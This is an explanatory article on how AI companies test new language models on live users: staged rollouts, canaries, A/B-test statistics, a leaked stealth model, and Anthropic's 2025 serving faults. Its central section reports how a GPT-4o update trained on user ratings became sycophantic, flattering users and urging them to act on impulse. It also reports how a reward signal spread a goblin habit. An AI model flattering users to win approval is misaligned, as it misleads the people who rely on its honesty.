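# Testing New AI Models on Live Users in Stages, and the Accidental Exposure of Unreleased Models

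## How a new model reaches users in stages

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version of a service to a few users first and then to more. Web companies have long released software this way, and companies that run large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, release new models in much the same way. A company may start with its own staff and then add invited customers. It may then send the new model a small share of production traffic (real requests from users of the live service) and increase that share over hours or weeks. If something goes wrong, the company returns traffic to the earlier version or withdraws access to the new one, which is called a rollback.

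During the weeks of staged testing, the unreleased model runs on live servers and its name appears in configuration files, so a mistake can expose it. In a name leak, outsiders see the model's name but cannot use the model. In an access leak, they can send requests to it.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's programming assistant Codex is a convenient example because OpenAI publishes the app's source code. Suppose a programmer opens Codex and asks it to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

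The app needs a model catalogue before the programmer types anything. This is the list of models that a server sends to the app, with settings for which ones to display. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a manual for developers building on Codex, instructs them to fetch this list before drawing the model menu. According to an independent guide, *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture* (2026), Codex has a built-in copy so that it can start without a network connection, then fetches a fresh copy from the server at startup. The fresh copy can add a model without an app update, so OpenAI can show users a new model name by editing a list on its own server. A wrong entry can reach users just as easily.

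When the programmer presses enter, the app sends a request to OpenAI's servers. The request contains a model identifier, which is the text string that software uses to name a model, such as gpt-5.4. The rest consists of instructions, descriptions of the tools that the model may use, and the conversation so far, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The servers return either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to read a file. If the call is to read a file, the app reads it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again. One message can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

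On OpenAI's side, the request passes through a router, the software that decides which model and which servers answer it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and the user's explicit requests. When a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. One name in the menu could therefore refer to several models even when OpenAI wasn't running a test.

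AI companies publish little about how their routers handle a change of version, but open-source software for the same job shows how it can work. Gateway API Inference Extension's *Inference Model Rewrite*, part of the manual for one such tool, describes two methods. An operator can map the model name in a request to a particular version, then change the mapping to switch versions. Or the operator can give two versions weights, such as 90 and 10, and the router picks between them at random in that proportion. With either method, the app keeps using the same model name and doesn't need to change.

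A developer can also switch to the new model at the servers. Google Cloud's *Perform roll out operations for GKE Inference Gateway* recommends setting up a new pool of machines next to the old one, splitting traffic between the two and keeping the old pool active in case of a rollback. To roll back, the developer only has to change the split, but this setup requires a second set of machines for as long as the test lasts.

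Another switch is the feature flag, a setting that turns a function on for chosen users without a new software release. It selects users, whereas a simple weighted split selects requests and can send the first message of a chatbot conversation to the old model and the second to the new one. arc42, a reference site on software quality, lists this among the ways a gradual release goes wrong, since the user meets inconsistent behaviour halfway through a task. It also costs money because, as Bolin notes, changing models mid-conversation prevents the servers from reusing computation from earlier rounds.

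Some routers avoid the problem by keeping a user on the same server. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tend to go to the server that took the first one. The drawback is that if the server is faulty, the same people keep getting bad answers while everyone else notices nothing.

### Who sees the answers

A developer can test a new model on real work in several ways, and does not have to use all of them or follow a fixed order. The main difference between them is who reads the model's answers.

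| Stage | Who sees the new model's answers | What the developer can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff, or its own systems | Obvious faults, irritating behaviour in daily work | Problems in uses that staff do not share |
| Invited access | Customers whom the developer picks | Success or failure on the customers' own tasks | Problems of people unlike those customers |
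| Disguised name | Anyone who tries the unnamed model | Opinions and failures across many kinds of work | Small differences from the old model |
| Shadow run | No user | Crashes, slowness, answers that differ from the old model's | Users' reactions |
| Canary deployment | A small share of live users or requests | Crashes, errors and slowness in live service | Rare failures, slight losses of quality |
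| A/B test | Users whom chance puts in the new group | Average differences in whatever the developer measures | Harm that the measurements leave out |
| Staged rollout | More users at each step | Overload, and rarer failures as traffic grows | Slight losses of quality, if the groups differ anyway |

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems before any public release. Staff tolerate faults and can describe them precisely, but they are few and may not run the same product as customers. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic reported that neither staff use nor its evaluations had at first reproduced the faults. Anthropic promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that more employees would use the exact public build instead of the version it uses to test new features.

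With invited access, the developer opens the model to selected outsiders, usually companies that build products on it. These companies can try the model on private code and documents that the developer has never seen. Windsurf, a startup that makes a code editor, had access to GPT-4.1 before its release in April 2025 and reported substantial gains, according to The Decoder. Such praise deserves some caution because the company may also be promoting the model. Windsurf was offering its users GPT-4.1 free for a week when its praise appeared.

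OpenAI tried the same model on a much larger group by hiding its name. On 3 April 2025 OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, announced a free model called Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) described it only as an early version of a coming model from "one of the model labs". Any OpenRouter user could try it, and the company said it had never before allowed this with an unreleased foundation model. OpenRouter also warned that it would log all prompts and answers so that it and the lab could study them. A second disguised model, Optimus Alpha, followed.

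On 14 April, during OpenAI's launch broadcast for GPT-4.1, the researcher Michelle Pokrass accidentally mentioned the name Quasar, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that day. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) then confirmed that both had been tests of the full-size GPT-4.1. OpenRouter shut down the two free versions immediately and let further requests fail, because redirecting them automatically to the paid model could have run up bills. OpenAI also confirmed the tests in Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), a podcast interview with Pokrass and her colleague Josh McGrath, and explained that it had wanted as much developer feedback as possible to make sure the model worked well in the real world.

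Hiding a model's maker should keep a famous name from influencing people's opinions, but this model was poorly disguised. One of the podcast's hosts remarked that the format of its replies had made it obvious that OpenAI built it. The test also had no control group. People chose the model themselves, it was free, and they knew it was unfinished. OpenAI could use the test to collect failures and impressions, but could hardly use it to measure how much better GPT-4.1 was than its predecessor.

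In a shadow run, the developer gives the new model copies of live requests but shows users only the old version's answers. Engineers can then compare the two sets of answers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's handbook for engineers who run large services, calls this technique traffic teeing. The new model's bad answers can't harm users, but the method has limits even for ordinary software. For instance, if both versions share a store of recent results, one will reuse the other's work, which makes the speed measurements worthless.

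Shadow testing is more limited for conversations than for a price-lookup service because a user's second message replies to what the old model wrote. The new model might have asked a different question or finished the job in one reply, and the developer can't learn how the user would have responded. A shadow model also can't safely edit the user's files, so a developer can follow a task with many tool calls only until the two models take different actions. A related method is replay, in which a new model answers stored past conversations.

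In a canary deployment, the developer sends a small share of production traffic to the new version, so some users receive its answers, and watches it before widening its use. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's chapter works through an example in which the new version fails on 20% of requests. A full release would cause errors on one in five user requests. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point, because the other 95% of requests still go to the old version.

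A developer could miss the fault in this example because one per cent may go unnoticed among errors from other causes. Engineers therefore need separate figures for the new version and for the old one, which acts as the control. Both should run at the same time, because comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday would confuse the effects of the release with the difference between a working day and a weekend. Google advises starting with a very small canary and looking only for the most obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, then enlarging it to study subtler ones.

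A canary is meant to catch a broken version, while an A/B test is meant to find out whether users prefer the new version or get more done with it. Google treats a canary as effectively an A/B test because engineers compare two versions side by side in both, but the distinction is useful for models. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares measured results. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from either the model or chance, and statistical tests can estimate how likely chance alone was to produce it. *Canary Release*, an article on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, says a canary should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test can take days to gather enough data. Users' preferences can also mislead developers, as when users in an A/B test seemed to like a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in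 April 2025 because it was too agreeable.

A staged rollout widens access to a new model in steps, by share of traffic or by customer group. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. 9to5Google (2026) reported that paying customers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would get it in ChatGPT and Codex from that day, while access through the API, the interface for outside software, had to wait for "different safeguards". Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the rollout would take many hours, as at earlier launches. He said OpenAI usually started with Pro and Enterprise accounts and then worked down to Plus, and that it accepted the annoyance of a random wait to keep the service stable.

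This is one employee's comment, and "usually" allows for exceptions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several launches in which Enterprise customers got the model later. GPT-5 went first to Plus, Pro, Team and Free users in August 2025, with Enterprise to follow "soon", and o3-pro reached Enterprise a week after Pro and Team. Sanders's reason concerns the load on the machines, not the quality of the answers. Releasing a model by price plan suits that purpose, but it would make a poor experiment, because Pro users probably bring different work to the model than Plus users do, and a difference in their complaints could come from the work rather than the model.

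### Why a worse model is harder to notice than a crash

When ordinary software crashes, the server returns an error code that a program counts, but a model that has become worse still returns fluent answers on time, with the code for success. For most live requests, nobody has a correct answer on file to check the reply against. One bad reply is also weak evidence that the model has become worse, because the software picks each word partly at random, and even a model that is working properly can give different answers to the same question.

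In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic deploys to small canary groups, but the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also could not freely read the affected conversations because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access.

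Developers can automate some of the monitoring. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model, meant to improve the length of answers, less than a week after deploying it because monitoring software had detected an increase in content flags. Software can count flags, but this doesn't reveal a slightly weaker argument or a subtly wrong piece of code. For those faults, developers have to rely on what users do, such as how often they press the thumbs-down button.

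### How many requests a test needs

Two small calculations show what a test of a given size can find. Take first a rare but unmistakable failure that occurs in a fraction *p* of requests. One request passes without the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the requests are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

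If a failure affects one request in 100,000, a test with 10,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of encountering it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 requests. (As a rule of thumb, it takes 3/*p* requests to have a 95% chance of encountering a failure that affects a fraction *p* of requests.) On a service with 10 million requests a day, a canary with 1% of the traffic handles 100,000 requests in a day and has a 63% chance of encountering the failure at least once. After a full release, the same failure occurs about 100 times a day. Even when the failure occurs, a person or program still has to recognise it.

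The second calculation concerns a common and mild problem. Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the answers they rate, and that the new model raises this to 5.5%. The developer wants an A/B test with 80% power, meaning that it detects a rise of this size four times out of five, and a 5% significance level, meaning that it raises a false alarm only one time in twenty when the models are equally good. The usual approximation for the number of ratings in each group is

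*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.055, the formula gives about 31,000 independent ratings in each group. Larger differences need far fewer ratings because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise from 5% to 6%, twice as large, needs only about 8,200 ratings per group, and a rise to 10% needs about 430. Google's broken version, which failed 20% of requests, would be distinguishable from a healthy one after a few dozen requests.

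There are also far fewer ratings than requests. If users rated one answer in a hundred, each group would need 3.1 million answers to produce 31,000 ratings. Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't, so even a clear result may not hold for all users.

Both calculations assume independent observations, but real requests are not independent. A programmer who asks Codex for one change may generate hundreds of requests, each repeating the conversation up to that point. All of them involve the same code, programming language and tools. If the rare failure depends on an unusual combination of these, a user's requests will all have that combination or all lack it, so the hundredth request adds little to the first. When 500 people each send 20 nearly identical requests, the test covers 10,000 requests but, in the extreme case, has only 500 independent chances to find the failure. The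 probability of seeing it then falls from 9.5% to 0.5%.

Ratings from the same person also tend to be alike, since some people press thumbs-down at every disappointment and others almost never do. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike one person's ratings are, from 0 (no likeness) to 1 (identical). With ten ratings each and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 31,000 ratings per group become about 59,000. Sticky routing can raise *ρ* further when some servers are faulty, because it gives some people a run of bad answers and others none. Extra requests from people already in the test help less and less, so a developer who needs a more precise result has to add more people, which exposes more users to a model that may be worse.

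## The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test and was withdrawn, April 2025

Adding more people to a test makes it more precise but doesn't change what it measures. In April 2025 OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April, then began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fullest account of the episode, adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

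### The review before launch

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate model and reviewed it.

The review included offline evaluations, in which each candidate answered fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, general chat and personality. OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. Staff also spent a lot of time talking to each candidate. These testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and judged whether the candidate felt helpful and respectful. The company called this a "vibe check" and meant it to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

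Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts), but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. For potentially frontier models, it also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

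OpenAI gave a candidate that reached this stage to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. OpenAI did not say how many users were in the April test or how long it lasted.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. Engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They tested these on users, and a version later called HH inside the company did best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

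The test was therefore a way to choose between several candidates as well as to check one of them. If users enjoy flattery and some candidates flatter more than others, choosing the one users like best will tend to favor a flattering one.

### How the model became sycophantic

OpenAI trains a chat model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, which may measure correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

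Using thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But each added signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. At *w* = 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If engineers then add a second signal with the same share and the same bias, the effect is the same as raising *w* to 0.4. The flattering answer now scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, although either signal added alone would have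 left the honest answer ahead.

According to OpenAI, the update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that later examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

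Memory's role is less certain. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes an effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree with a doubtful claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

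### Why a test of liking can favour the fault

OpenAI used user ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. If people press thumbs-up when a model flatters them, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and its higher ratings in the test then look like an improvement. A larger sample would not have corrected this bias and would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

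Experiments suggest that many people do reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a version that took their side or one that didn't, as in an A/B test. People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, and they trusted the chatbot more. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that people rated the sycophantic version's quality 9% higher on average and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that chose between the two chatbots on these measures would have released the sycophantic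 one.

The experiment probably exaggerates the choice OpenAI faced, because the other chatbot it tested had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people enjoy being treated that way, and a balanced assistant would not do it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made a milder comparison between four assistants built from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the accurate assistant as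 less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per assistant and could have missed a modest difference.

So users don't always prefer a more flattering model, but their satisfaction scores may not reflect a very large loss of accuracy, and can be lower for a model that corrects them.

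There is also evidence that the preference for agreement is weak overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on two models' answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection made by Anthropic and 1.5 points in one that drew on annotators from five countries. Much of the preference was also harmless, since people often favoured agreement when the user was right.

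But the gap in Chatbot Arena grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. In the five-country collection, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so the result depends a good deal on who gives the ratings and what they think their task is. ChatGPT's users, like the voters in Chatbot Arena, were choosing the answer they personally preferred. Their average rating over all conversations could stay high while the model got worse at the personal ones, where bad advice can do the most damage.

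### The decision to launch

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

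Both accounts could be accurate if the concern appeared in the chat channel but not in the formal test results. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease should stop an update that had done well on every measurement. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That criticism seems right, because OpenAI ran the vibe checks to find problems that the numbers would miss, so good numbers were weak grounds for dismissing the testers' doubts. But experienced testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off, and OpenAI had no rule for deciding when that was serious enough to delay a release.

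### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI spent the next two days studying early usage and feedback. By then everyone already had the new version, so the staged rollout had given the company little chance to notice the problem while only some users were affected. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, and on Monday it started a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote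 that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

Changing the system prompt is faster than rolling back the model because the servers add the prompt to each conversation as text, so new requests can use the new version once an engineer has edited it. To roll back the model, the company has to move hundreds of millions of people's traffic to machines running another version without overloading them. OpenAI said it took a day to do this in order to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

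A new prompt, however, doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the tendency to flatter remains in them. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point during the episode, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later agreed in its GPT-5 system card, which described system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than further training.

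The prompt also caused some confusion about the origin of the fault. Willison compared the old and new versions, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an "antidote". This made the old wording look like the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that it was not, and other observers pointed out that the "vibe" instruction had been in the prompt long before the fault appeared.

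The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned users to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly complained were too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. The withdrawn update, HH, was in general use for only about four days, so it can't account for a pattern that ran through the spring and summer.

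### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two statements, OpenAI promised changes to its training, tests and rules for approving a launch. Outsiders can check some of these changes more easily than others.

| Promise, April and May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good | Hard to verify; OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 without a pass mark |
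| Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process | Done by August 2025, for GPT-5 |
| Improve A/B tests | OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5's early A/B tests |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, for users who want to give direct feedback before launch | No clear evidence of such a programme |
| Rely less on short-term feedback | OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback, without details |
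| Let users choose between several default personalities | Done in 2025 |

The clearest improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. During training, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI then checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April A/B test had lacked this measurement. It is stronger evidence than the test-conversation score, because a model trained to reduce a sycophancy score might improve on similar test questions without improving as much in real conversations.

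There is much less evidence for the alpha phase. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025) reported that a list of "alpha models" appeared in the ordinary ChatGPT app on 24 September 2025, apparently by mistake, and that OpenAI quickly removed it. The company was evidently testing models under that label, but the incident doesn't show that users could volunteer to try them.

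The promise to block launches is even harder to judge, because outsiders usually see only the models that a company decides to release. OpenAI said it would act on qualitative signals even without an exact measurement. That would have covered the testers' doubts about HH, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch.

OpenAI also still had a reason to care about the measurements that had favoured HH. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5 was released, said the company wanted to measure long-term usefulness and not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It added that OpenAI still paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. Some users then found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer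 version was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal isn't evidence of a return to flattery, because people also return to a product that is useful, but a count of daily users doesn't show whether usefulness or flattery brought them back.

### The goblins in GPT-5

The choice of personalities led to a stranger fault, which grew over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how its models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin"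 by 52%.

This did not look alarming at the time. A word that appears in 4 of every 100,000 answers would still be rare after a 175% rise, appearing in 11. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and gives the user no reason to think anything is wrong.

With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became common enough for staff and users to notice. OpenAI searched its production traffic and found them concentrated among people who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

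The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion as they did with it. Reinforcement learning changes one set of weights that all the personalities share, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The wider investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions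 of frogs were legitimate.

An A/B test could easily have measured the word's growing use if someone had thought to count it. Thumbs ratings would have been less useful, because a slightly odd metaphor rarely spoils an answer. Comparing each model only with the one before it also makes slow growth easy to miss.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex, so this time OpenAI knew about the habit before release. The habit was mostly harmless, and OpenAI dealt with it by adding an instruction to Codex that discouraged mentioning goblins. The app receives its instructions through the model catalogue. OpenAI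 also published a command for users who would rather keep the creatures. It takes the instructions for gpt-5.5 from the app's stored copy of the catalogue, deletes the lines that mention goblins and starts Codex with the rest.

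## Anthropic's serving and product faults of 2025 and 2026

The flattery and the goblins in OpenAI's models came from training. A model can also give worse answers when its weights haven't changed but something goes wrong in the servers that run it or the app around it. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 and again, for different reasons, in March and April 2026. After each episode, Anthropic published a postmortem, an engineers' account of what failed and why. Most of what is publicly known comes from these two accounts, and outsiders can't check figures such as the share of requests that went wrong.

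The 2025 faults were in the serving software. Customers reached Claude through Anthropic's apps and API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic ran the models on three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and wanted customers to get equally good answers from all three, so its engineers had to check any change to the serving software on every kind of chip.

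### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing to raise Claude Sonnet 4's limit from 200,000 tokens to a million and had configured some servers for the longer window. The feature became public on 12 August, when Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* that Anthropic was catching up with Google and OpenAI. On 5 August, Anthropic's router had already begun sending some short requests to the long-context servers, which gave worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

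For that week, some customers were using servers meant for an unreleased feature. They were still getting Sonnet 4 and had not tried to use the longer window, so this wasn't an access leak in the usual sense. They also couldn't tell which servers had answered them. Anthropic hasn't explained why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. Some methods of extending a context window change how a model represents the position of each token, which can make it slightly worse on short texts, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it used one.

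The error appeared on the cloud services at about the same time as the feature. On Bedrock, misrouting began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), the feature reached Vertex AI on 26 August, and misrouting began there the next day, affecting fewer than one request in 250,000.

On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers. The change accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share.

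Sticky routing concentrated the harm on some users. Suppose that 1,000 people each send 20 requests during an hour when 16% of requests go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server afresh for each request, about 97% of them would reach a wrong server at least once, typically for three requests. If it always kept each person on one server, 160 people would have all 20 requests go to a wrong server, and the other 840 would be unaffected. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server over the whole period.

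Engineers corrected the routing rules so that short and long requests went to separate groups of servers. They deployed the fix on 4 September, and it reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

### Corrupted output and the missing token

Two more faults appeared in late August, both in the step where the software chooses the next token. The chips first calculate a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents the model from occasionally writing something absurd.

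On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the Google chips, called TPUs, that served its own API. A performance optimisation then sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Anthropic's largest models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic rolled back the change and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

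On 29 August, before its postmortem, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). It attributed the problem to a rollout of its "inference stack", the software that runs the model. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. The dates match those of the corrupted output, although Anthropic did not connect the two in its postmortem. If they were the same fault, Anthropic had removed it from Opus 4.1 by 28 August but left it on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

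The other fault went back to at least December 2024, when engineers discovered that the TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. In a simplified example, a probability of 0.401 becomes about 0.4004 in this 16-bit format. If one step records the highest probability as 0.401, and another keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least 0.401, the second step drops the most probable token.

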